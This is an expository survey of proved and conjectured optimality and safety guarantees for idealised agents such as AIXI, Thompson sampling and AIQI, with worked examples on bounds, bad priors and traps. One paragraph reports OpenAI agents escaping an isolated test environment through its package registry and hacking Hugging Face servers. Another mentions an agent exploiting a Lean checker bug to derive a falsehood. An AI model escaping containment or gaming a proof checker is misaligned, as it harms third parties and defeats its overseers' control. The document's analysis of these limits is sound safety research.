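# Formal guarantees of optimality and safety for advanced AI: what has been proved and what is conjectured

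## What a formal guarantee about an AI system says

A formal guarantee about an AI system is a theorem that every system meeting certain conditions has a certain property. Computer scientists have proved similar theorems about compilers and an operating-system kernel. Since about 2000, a smaller group of researchers has tried to prove them about artificial agents, including agents far more capable than any that exist. They want to show, for instance, that an agent will eventually act as well as possible, or that it will let people switch it off.

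Formal guarantees are attractive because a proof can cover every input at once, while a test settles only one case. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) explain that the safety of a program is a claim about every input and every number of steps (logicians call that form Π₁), so no finite list of passed tests establishes it, while a single successful attack refutes it. But a proof covers the inputs only within a mathematical model, and the problems are usually in the model's assumptions.

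### Eight buttons

A toy case introduces the vocabulary. An agent faces a panel of eight buttons. The same button always gives a reward of 1 when pressed, and the other seven give 0. The agent does not know which button gives the reward.

The *environment* takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It is modelled as a probability rule, and here it is the panel. The *history* is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, such as "button 3, nothing; button 5, nothing". A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or the odds of each action, from the history. "Press the buttons in order until one gives a reward, then keep pressing that one" is a policy. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a general framework in which the environment's response may depend on the whole history.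 The theory therefore also covers environments that change over time, hide information or permanently reduce rewards after one mistake.

*Value* is the expected reward that a policy collects from a given point on. Theorists usually *discount* it by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, for some γ below 1, and they rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knows which button pays has value 1. If button 8 pays, the in-order policy collects nothing for seven steps and 1 per step after that, for a value of 0.9^7, or about 0.48. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in some comparison class, commonly without discounting. Compared with a policy that goes straight to the right button, the in-order policy has regret 7 in the worst case and 3.5 on average.

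A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, the weights it gives its hypotheses before seeing any data. Here the prior is 1/8 for each button. After each observation, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The new weights are the *posterior*. When the agent presses button 1 and gets nothing, the weight on that button's hypothesis drops to 0 and the other seven weights rise to 1/7 each.

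All of this assumes *realizability*, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has positive prior weight. On the panel, it means that exactly one button really does pay, every time. When the hypotheses must also cover the effects of the agent's own policy, or of other agents like it, the same assumption is called *grain of truth* and is much harder to satisfy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that realizability may be unrealistic but is usually at least consistent, whereas the grain-of-truth assumption can contradict itself in a game, because two rock-paper-scissors players cannot both predict the other and win.

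### The five pieces

Any guarantee has a model of the agent, a class of environments, a property, a set of assumptions and a strength. Leike and colleagues' main theorem illustrates all five.

The agent uses *Thompson sampling*. It draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and draws again once it has covered nearly all the discount weight. At γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90 percent of that weight. On the panel, the agent may keep pressing a dud until it draws again. The model of the agent includes unlimited computing power, because the agent must find the best policy for any hypothesis it draws. The class of environments can be any countable set. The property is *asymptotic optimality*, which means that the agent's value approaches the best possible value as time goes to infinity. The main assumption is realizability.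 The strength is "in mean", so the expected shortfall goes to zero, at no stated rate.

The strength of a formal claim is easy to overestimate. A claim may hold *always*, on every history that could occur. It may hold *almost surely*, with probability 1, which allows only exceptions with total probability zero, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. It may hold *with probability at least 1 − δ*, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) describes a guarantee of this form in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning: with high probability over the training samples, the learner's loss is close to the smallest loss available within its hypothesis class. A claim may also hold *on average*, which still allows rare disasters, or *in the limit*, which guarantees nothing at any finite time.

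A theorem can combine these grades. Leike and colleagues' theorem holds on average and in the limit, and they point out that it allows infinitely many bad mistakes, provided that their probability shrinks to zero. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) proved a stronger guarantee for a different agent, one that predicts its own future rewards without modelling the world. Almost surely, from some step on, that agent's value stays within a chosen ε of the best. The result requires a grain-of-truth assumption, and it does not specify when that step comes either.

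The property a guarantee covers needs as much scrutiny as the strength of the guarantee. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent caught in an inescapable trap still satisfies asymptotic optimality, because every action open to it is equally bad and therefore optimal.

### One theorem, with its proof

Let ν stand for a hypothesis, w(ν) for its prior weight and ν(x) for the probability it gives to a sequence of outcomes x. The *Bayesian mixture* ξ is the weighted average of them all:

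ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over every hypothesis ν.

No term in the sum is negative. Throw away all but one and what remains cannot be larger than the total, so for every hypothesis ν and every sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

This is the *dominance* inequality. To get a bound on errors from it, score predictions by *log loss*: a predictor that gave probability p to what then happened loses log₂(1/p) bits. Certainty costs 0 bits, a coin flip 1, a one-in-eight shot 3. Probabilities of successive outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total loss of ξ on the whole sequence is log₂(1/ξ(x)). Take logarithms of the dominance inequality and rearrange:

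log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(x)) + log₂(1/w(ν)).

This proves that the mixture's total loss never exceeds ν's by more than log₂(1/w) bits, which is 3 bits when w = 1/8. The bound has the strongest grade, "always", and the proof does not assume that ν is true.

The panel example confirms the arithmetic. Suppose button 8 pays and the agent presses the buttons in order. The mixture gives the first failure probability 7/8, the second 6/7, and so on down to 1/2 for the seventh, and then gives the payout at button 8 probability 1. The product of these probabilities is exactly 1/8, so the loss is 3 bits. If button 1 pays instead, the mixture loses all 3 bits on the first press. The true hypothesis loses nothing in either case, so all 3 bits are excess loss, and the mixture predicts perfectly afterwards.

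Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that if the truth μ is among the hypotheses, the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones have an expected sum over all time of at most ln(1/w(μ)). For w(μ) = 1/8, that bound is 2.08. The expected number of steps on which the mixture's probability for a given outcome is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 208, however long the agent runs.

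When there are infinitely many hypotheses, their weights must shrink towards zero, so no single constant bounds the loss for all of them. A hypothesis with weight 2 to the power of minus a billion has a bound of a billion bits. Guessing 50:50 on yes-or-no outcomes also stays within that bound for the first billion steps, so over that stretch the bound is *vacuous*: true, but it excludes nothing. If the hypotheses form a continuum, such as every possible bias of a coin, no single one has positive weight, so the theorem's bound does not apply. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) replaces it with a bound that grows with the logarithm of time. For the coin, this is about 10 bits after a million tosses, plus a constant.

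The theorem is also only about prediction. If button 1 is a dud, an agent that presses it forever has a prediction loss of log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, on the first press and none after that, yet it never earns anything. Getting from good predictions to good actions requires further theorems with further assumptions. The best-known case is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that plans with a mixture over all computable environments. Its prediction bound doesn't require realizability, but *Embedded Agency* notes that the existing optimality results for its actions do.

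### When the truth is not on the list

In a noisy version of the panel, button k gives a reward nine times in ten under hypothesis k, and every other button does so one time in ten. The real panel matches none of the eight hypotheses, because every button gives a reward at random half the time.

The dominance bound still holds, so the mixture stays within 3 bits of the best hypothesis. But each hypothesis now loses an average of 0.74 bits more per press than the truth would, or about 740 bits over a thousand presses, and the mixture falls behind the truth at about the same rate.

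The posterior behaves worse, because it never settles. If the agent keeps pressing button 1, each payment multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. Payments and failures are equally likely, so the odds follow a random walk that passes every level in both directions infinitely often. The agent keeps alternating between being almost certain that button 1 is the good one and almost certain that it is not. *Embedded Agency* lists such oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability, along with miscalibrated probabilities, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages and wrong causal structure.

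How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how close the best hypothesis stays to the truth. Hutter shows that if its total divergence from the truth never exceeds some constant c, the bound rises only from ln(1/w) to ln(1/w) + c. On the noisy panel, the divergence grows with every press, so no such c exists. Vituri and Feder instead measure regret against the closest hypothesis in the class, and find that the worst-case regret is then roughly what it would be if the class contained the truth. This is reassuring, but predicting nearly as well as the closest hypothesis is a modest goal, since that hypothesis may be a poor one.

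The posterior can fail to converge even to the closest distribution. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* gives a simple logistic regression model in which this happens with probability 1, although the closest distribution starts with substantial prior weight. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports similar failures in linear models. Both results are consistent with dominance, because a mixture of wrong hypotheses can predict better than any of its members. The log loss therefore stays within its bound even when the posterior doesn't converge to a useful hypothesis.

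### Five statuses

Claims in this field differ a good deal in how finished they are. Five statuses cover them.

- Proved. The mixture bound is an example: the argument is complete, and it holds for any list of hypotheses whatever.
- Proved under an assumption nobody has established for real systems, which makes it a *conditional theorem*. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) contains a proof that the posterior concentrates on the true theory of the world if that theory has positive prior weight. Nobody has shown that any real system's hypotheses include it.
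- Sketched, with some steps not worked out. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores giving an AI the primary goal of being switched off, with a switch that any dangerous ability would bring within its reach. Conitzer calls the basic argument "imprecise and anything but watertight" and discusses which assumptions might support a proof.
- Conjectured. Leike and colleagues expect Thompson sampling to be asymptotically optimal almost surely if the agent draws a new hypothesis at every step and the discounting meets strong conditions. They offer no proof.
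- Refuted or withdrawn. For the version that draws once per horizon, the same almost-sure claim is false.

Leike and colleagues refute the stronger claim with a small construction. For every k, the agent has a hypothesis that a path to a better reward opens after step k. In the true world the path never opens. The agent can never rule out all the later openings, so it keeps trying the path, and at γ = 0.9 each try leaves its value at least 0.045 below the optimum. With probability 1, these failed tries recur forever. They also become rare enough that the "in mean" theorem still holds, so changing only the phrase that specifies the guarantee's strength turns a proved claim into a refuted one.

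### How the proofs work

A few methods recur. *Dominance by a mixture*, the argument above, consists of keeping one term of a sum, dropping the rest and taking logarithms. *Martingale bounds* apply to quantities whose expected next value equals (or does not exceed) the present one. On a noisy panel that does match one of the hypotheses, such a bound limits the chance that the true hypothesis ever falls below a hundredth of its prior weight to at most 1 in 100. A *reduction* turns any solver for one task into a solver for a task already known to be impossible. For example, Kang and Kim place an arbitrary program in front of one that breaks the rules. A perfect detector of unsafe programs would then also detect whether the arbitrary program ever halts, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

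Arguments from *self-reference and fixed points* apply when an agent's predictions must cover the agent itself. The prover looks for predictions that remain correct after the agent acts on them. The reflective oracles in *Embedded Agency* achieve this by answering at random where a definite answer would make itself false. *Symmetry counting* finds how often a property holds by relabelling cases instead of solving them. For example, if one of eight buttons gives a reward, relabelling the buttons turns any pressing order into any other, so every order that tries each button once needs 4.5 presses on average to find the right one. *Exhaustive checking by machine* goes through every state a system can reach. A machine with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states, so Kang and Kim consider this hopeless for real computers, which have billions of bits. The usual substitute is an *invariant*, a property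 that holds at the start, still holds after every step, and rules out any violation.

### From the model to the machine

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most widely adopted among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean has a small trusted core, the kernel, that checks proofs nobody needs to trust beforehand, which makes it suitable for proofs written by an AI (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

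A checked proof relates a system to a model of it, but does not show that the model matches the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this point from a 1985 work by Smith. In the paper's example, software records a payment as within budget, but the record does not establish that the service charged no extra fees.

Kang and Kim list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but cannot establish. First, the proof checker must accept only valid proofs. Lean's developers have had to fix several bugs in 2026 that violated this condition, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to derive a falsehood in two separate ways. Second, the underlying theory must be consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Third, the *specification*, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do, has to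 capture what people mean by "safe". Fourth, the deployed system must do nothing that the model used in the proof cannot do.

The fourth condition failed in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on hacking exercises inside an isolated test environment that it had tested and validated. The agents escaped through the package registry, the only component with some internet access. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran their own code on dozens of its live servers. In the model behind the tests, the registry was a channel for fetching software packages, but the real registry could also be made to send its own requests. Kang and Kim observe that a proof that the environment was safe in that model would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

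## Optimality proofs for agents that can learn any computable environment

The mixture bound guarantees that a Bayesian agent learns to predict what happens to it. Proving that such an agent also learns to act well has been much harder. The first optimality theorems, from around 2000, turned out to guarantee very little. The agents with the best guarantees today all act at random some of the time.

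### AIXI

Hutter's agent AIXI has a hypothesis for every environment that a computer program could simulate, including environments with chance events. The prior weight of a hypothesis ν is 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments start with more weight. The programs run on a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are many such machines, and K(ν) depends on which one is used, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language.

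Let ξ be the mixture with these weights, h the history, and e a *percept*, meaning an observation together with its reward r. At step k, an AIXI with a lifespan of m steps takes the action

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ).

Each max runs over the actions available at one step, and each Σ runs over the percepts that might follow. On the panel of eight buttons with two presses left, the first press earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/8. If it does, the best next move is to press the same button again, for a total reward of 2. If it fails, which has probability 7/8, the best move is to try another button, which earns the reward with probability 1/7. The expected total reward is therefore 2/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 0.375. Later papers replace the fixed lifespan with discounting.

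*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments under AIXI's prior, although other agents can collect more reward in some environments. This is proved, but it follows almost immediately from AIXI's definition, because the formula picks whichever action maximises that average, and an agent with a different prior would maximise a different one.

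### Hutter's two theorems

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter looked for guarantees beyond optimal average performance. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. Hutter proved that the best policy for a mixture is Pareto optimal, provided that every environment in the mixture has positive weight. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one, its weighted average performance would be higher, but the mixture's best policy already has the highest weighted average.

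The same reasoning limits how much a rival can gain in one environment by accepting a loss in another. Suppose a rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, which has a 10-bit program, and the loss is 0.01. It can do better by at most 0.32 in an environment with a 15-bit program, because the first environment has 32 times the weight.

The second theorem is about learning. A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in each of them as the lifespan grows. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the mixture's best policy is too. The self-optimising policy's shortfall from the best possible average goes to zero in every environment, so the weighted average of its shortfalls does too. The mixture's best policy has a weighted average shortfall at least as small. Since no shortfall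 is negative, its shortfall in an environment with weight w is at most 1/w times that average, and so also goes to zero.

The condition holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and no action puts any state permanently out of reach. It fails for the class of all computable environments, which includes the following two. In one, pressing button 1 first brings a reward of 1 forever, and pressing button 2 first brings 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. No policy does well in both, so this theorem does not apply to AIXI with its full set of hypotheses.

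### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other policy is too, including one that always takes the same action.

For any policy, no rival does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. Such a rival would have to choose a different action after some history. There is a computable environment that replays that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse there. This environment is computable even when the policy is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action.

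### A prior that predicts disaster

Leike and Hutter also showed how much depends on the prior. Suppose a panel has two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 0.1 per press, and button B gives 1. The agent assigns weight 0.05 to this true description and 0.95 to a "hell" hypothesis, in which A also gives 0.1 but pressing B once reduces the reward to 0 forever.

Pressing A forever has value 0.1 under both hypotheses. Pressing B has value 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, including the value of anything the agent would learn from it. So the agent presses A and receives 0.1. That outcome had probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the weights stay at 0.05 and 0.95, and the next step's calculation is the same. The agent therefore presses A forever and earns a tenth of what it could. Realizability holds throughout, and the agent correctly predicts every reward it receives.

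The general theorem holds for any computable policy π and any ε above 0. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture and add one environment, which copies the mixture's predictions while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. They weight the added environment and the original mixture in the ratio 1 to ε. AIXI then follows π for as long as it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so. In the example the ratio is 19 to 1, so ε is about 0.053.

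Counting the extra bits a machine needs to run the original machine's programs doesn't rule out such priors as contrived. The machine behind the bad prior needs at most ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ extra bits, which is 5 in the example. In pure prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors, but AIXI has no such guarantee. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy is its value in the universal mixture, so AIXI has the highest score by definition when it uses that same mixture as its prior. With a bad prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Under a suitably chosen mixture, a policy of doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum.

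Some optimality results still hold in special cases. For example, an agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it. But for the full class of environments, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior.

### What a deterministic agent cannot achieve

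Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the prior in this way, since it requires success in each environment separately. It has two main forms. *Strong* asymptotic optimality requires the agent's shortfall from the best possible value to go to zero almost surely. The *weak* form requires this only of the shortfall averaged over time, so the agent may make bad mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

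Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They also prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, under any computable discount function.

The proof uses two worlds. In the first, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. At γ = 0.9, an agent about to play down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.36, so a strongly optimal policy must stop making such runs after some step T. The second world is identical until T, after which a run of three downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every down from the third onwards. The policy never makes that run, so its value never exceeds 0.5, while unlocking the reward has a value of 0.81. For general discounting, the proof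 gives a gap of at least 1/4 between the policy's value and the optimal value.

Kim and Lee cite this theorem as ruling out *ε-optimality*, a final shortfall of at most ε, for every ε below 1/4. The printed proof establishes slightly less, because it assumes a policy that is exactly optimal in the first world. At γ = 0.9, a policy that occasionally makes a run of three downs falls short by only 0.14 in that world. It is therefore 0.2-optimal there, and it also unlocks the reward in the second world. With discounting by γ^k, requiring a longer run extends the argument to every ε below 1/6.

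The proof also depends on determinism. An agent that acts at random may have no fixed step after which it is certain never to try the run. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this fact to build an agent, Inq, that is more likely to explore when it expects an experiment to reduce its uncertainty about the environment. The paper proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable probabilistic environments if its planning horizon is bounded. Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality notions had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible.

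### Why Thompson sampling escapes the bad prior

A Thompson sampling agent, which draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts on it for a while, also escapes the hell prior. In the two-button example, it draws the true hypothesis with probability 0.05 each time, so on average it first presses B on its twentieth draw. It then receives a reward of 1 and permanently drops the hell hypothesis.

Leike and colleagues prove the general theorem, that the expected shortfall goes to zero, by comparing the predictions of the hypotheses that keep some posterior weight. The posterior weights form a martingale, so they converge. The hypotheses that keep some weight come to make the same predictions about the results of the agent's own behaviour. This is of little use for AIXI, because two hypotheses can make the same predictions about button A forever and never be tested on B. A Thompson sampler, however,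 follows the best policy for each of the remaining hypotheses with at least some fixed probability. Hypotheses that make the same predictions about the results of its behaviour must therefore also predict the same reward for each of those policies.

Let ρ be the drawn hypothesis and μ the true environment. The best policy for μ earns about as much under ρ as under μ. The best policy for ρ, which the agent is following, earns at least that much under ρ, and it earns about as much under μ as under ρ. The agent's policy is therefore nearly optimal in μ.

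*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, explains the intuition by dividing the bad hypotheses an agent might draw into two groups. Some predict more reward than the agent can actually get, and acting on them reveals the error. Others predict too little reward, and they lose weight when the agent draws a good hypothesis and earns more than they predicted.

Leike and colleagues also prove that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step approaches zero. This proof also assumes *recoverability*, roughly that the agent can always make up for its mistakes. They consider this assumption unavoidable. Both theorems assume realizability.

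### AIQI, an agent without a world model

All the agents described so far learn a model of the environment. Much practical reinforcement learning is *model-free*, meaning it skips the model and learns directly how much reward each action tends to bring. In February 2026, Kim and Lee gave the first optimality proof for a model-free universal agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI).

AIQI predicts its own *return*, the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. At each step it does three things.

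1. For each available action, it computes the odds of every possible return.
2. It averages over those odds to get an estimated value for the action, known as a *Q-value*.
3. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random.

The agent must wait H steps to learn an action's return, so AIQI keeps N separate predictors, with N at least H, and uses them in rotation. Each predictor uses a copy of the history that records a return only at every Nth step, so all the returns it needs are already known. Like ξ, each predictor is a Bayesian mixture, but its hypotheses are about returns rather than environments.

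Kim and Lee specify settings that achieve the almost-sure guarantee described above (Theorem 4.6). Setting H = 66, M = 1,000 and N = 104, with one random choice per thousand steps, is enough for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must include the true probabilities of the returns AIQI will get. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI acts, and therefore on the mixture itself.

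The proof has three stages:

- *Dominance.* The true return-predictor has positive weight, so the dominance inequality holds for the mixture over returns.
- *Merging.* A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins applies whenever one distribution dominates another in this way. As data accumulate, their forecasts of the whole future become almost surely indistinguishable. AIQI's estimates therefore converge on the true values of its actions, given how it will behave afterwards. Random choices ensure that this also holds for actions it rarely takes.
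- *Policy improvement.* AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it could gain little by changing only its next action. Its total shortfall is at most this small one-step gap plus γ times the expected shortfall one step later. Applying the inequality 39 times, with the settings above, leaves a remainder of at most 0.9^39, or about 0.016, plus the accumulated one-step gaps.

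Theorem 4.8 compares AIQI with AIXI. For any mixture over the class of environments, AIQI's value in that mixture eventually comes within ε of the best possible, which AIXI achieves by definition. Before then, the two agents can act differently. Under the hell prior, AIXI never presses B, whereas AIQI sooner or later presses it at random, which settles the posterior and removes the reason for the two agents to differ.

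Theorem 4.10 shows that AIQI can fail to learn from a history that another policy produced, even when a self-optimising policy exists. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, the agent plays short episodes. Playing action 1 throughout an episode earns 1, starting with action 1 and then deviating earns 0, and starting with any other action earns a sure reward of, say, 0.2. The policy that produced the history often started with action 1 but played it to the end only one time in ten. From this history, AIQI estimates that starting with action 1 is worth 0.1, half the sure reward, so it avoids the best strategy. AIXI plans with a model of the environment, so it does not value action 1 as if it would deviate as often as the other policy did.

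The proof method also repairs an earlier optimality result for Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI learns one model of the environment and another of its own behaviour, and uses both to estimate the value of each action without planning ahead. Kim and Lee say the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions, including one called *off-policy sensibility*. They remove that assumption by adding random exploration at rate τ and reusing the chain of inequalities from the AIQI proof. The new theorem covers only the modified agent, which it shows is ε-optimal, where ε depends on τ.

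### The grain of truth problem

AIXI is an incomputable agent that considers only computable hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues point out that it therefore lies outside its own hypothesis class and cannot consider a world containing another AIXI. Enlarging the class does not obviously help, because the best policy for the larger class may lie outside that class too.

Game theorists Kalai and Lehrer met the same difficulty in 1993, when they asked for a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. A single Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, trivially qualifies but leaves the players nothing to learn. Several impossibility results followed.

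The obstacle is self-reference. Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 1 only if the answer is "no". A definite "yes" or "no" would be wrong. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers such questions about programs that may themselves consult it. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below the threshold, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. In this example it answers "yes" half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the random answer is allowed.

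Consider all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. The best response to a mixture of these strategies is also in this class, because choosing it requires comparing the expected rewards of actions, and the oracle can make those comparisons. Ties are settled at random, which is why AIQI's definition allows random tie-breaking.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove that such a class contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known game repeated forever, Bayesian players with these beliefs converge to an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. When the game is unknown, players who use Thompson sampling converge to one. A 2016 conference version claimed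 to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, but Wyeth and colleagues report that it did not formulate or prove a solution fully correctly.

They also show that their strategies are *limit-computable*. An ordinary program can output a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but there is never a known bound on the current guess's error. This is weaker than computability, but it means the oracle can be approximated.

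Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to model agents that regard themselves as part of the world. Such an agent has hypotheses about whole universes, including its own behaviour, and predicts its own actions along with its percepts, so it can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies playing a prisoner's dilemma can both cooperate, because each expects the other to make the same choice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, each agent's policy eventually stays within ε of the best policy by its own beliefs. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because those beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

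### Computability, speed and safety

None of these agents is computable when the class includes all computable environments. For deterministic agents, this is unavoidable. Lattimore and Hutter take any computable policy and build an environment that runs the policy's own program, gives a reward of 0 for the action the program picks, and gives a reward of 1 for any other. The policy gets no reward there, so no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee ran a computable approximation of AIQI on small games such as Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. Their theorem covers that program only if its limited set of hypotheses includes the true probabilities of its returns.

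The theorems also give no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large. With eight actions and the settings above, the argument in the AIQI proof applies only once the gap between the predicted and true distributions has fallen below about 10^−153, and the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes.

The results do not guarantee safety either, because an agent caught in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also notes. If the hell hypothesis about the two buttons were true, a Thompson sampler would almost surely press B eventually and receive 0 forever, but it would still meet its theorem's definition of optimality.

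## Bounds on loss when mistakes are permanent or the true world is not among the hypotheses

An asymptotically optimal agent can still fall into traps. A good bound on regret would prevent this, because regret counts everything the agent has lost since the first step, but no such bound exists without extra assumptions.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent must open one of two identical-looking doors. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to 0. If a policy opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T when the left door is the good one and pT when the right door is. These add up to T, so if both cases are equally likely, every policy has an expected regret of T/2.

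This impossibility result is proved, and it holds even with realizability, since both worlds are among the agent's hypotheses. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent learns which world it is in only from its first observation, after a mistake can no longer be undone.

According to Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, learning theorists usually avoid the problem either by assuming that the environment has no traps or by dividing time into episodes and not counting damage carried over from earlier ones. Algorithms built to have low regret by the second measure, over a broad enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a video game, but Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as examples where it is not, when no simulation is accurate enough to train in.

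### Exploration and destruction

Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, but it is still enough to get an agent killed. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove this for any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities. They also make the *No Heaven Assumption*, that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, the maximum. This allows occasional perfect rewards but rules out an endless run of nearly perfect ones.

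The conclusion covers any event E, such as the agent's destruction. With probability 1, either E happens or E stops being *accessible*. An event is accessible if there are

- a recognisable situation that keeps recurring forever,
- a computable deterministic policy,
- a number of steps k, and
- a probability ε above 0,

such that following the policy for k steps from that situation brings about E with probability at least ε.

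Suppose an agent keeps returning to the edge of a cliff but jumps only a finite number of times, say three. Consider a second world that is identical except that a fourth jump leads to a reward of 1 forever. This world is computable, so the agent has to do well there too. But it never makes the fourth jump, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds. Its value in the second world stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish, while jumping would be worth 1. The agent is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the premise, so it must jump infinitely often. If each jump is fatal with probability at least 0.01, the chance of surviving a thousand jumps is at most 1 in 23,000, and the chance of surviving them all is zero.

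One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he did not meet this standard of asymptotic optimality.

A second version covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents and requires the dangerous situation to recur with a positive long-run frequency. The known asymptotically optimal agents explore enough that the same outcome follows even without the No Heaven Assumption.

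Both versions of the theorem are conditional, and the paper's title claims more than they prove. An agent that builds a fence along the cliff may also make its destruction inaccessible, which is part of what the title calls being "incapacitated". Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity before it became unable to destroy itself, noting that psychiatric hospitals restrict even pens. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't give a time by which destruction must occur, so an agent could run safely for a very long time before an experiment destroys it.

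The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't rule out the "fourth jump leads to heaven" world. An agent that ruled out such worlds in advance could stop jumping, but it would lose its guarantee if one of them were real. AIXI considers every computable world but stops testing the unlikely ones. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior probability that the second action never gives a reward is 1/2. With γ = 0.9, trying it on the first step and then playing safe if it fails is worth 0.5875, so a Bayesian agent should explore. If a try at step 100 also fails, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.456, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops trying permanently. The authors find this reasonable, given what happens to agents that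 keep exploring.

### Asking someone who knows

The two-door problem becomes easy if somebody present knows which door is which. Several proofs rely on such a person.

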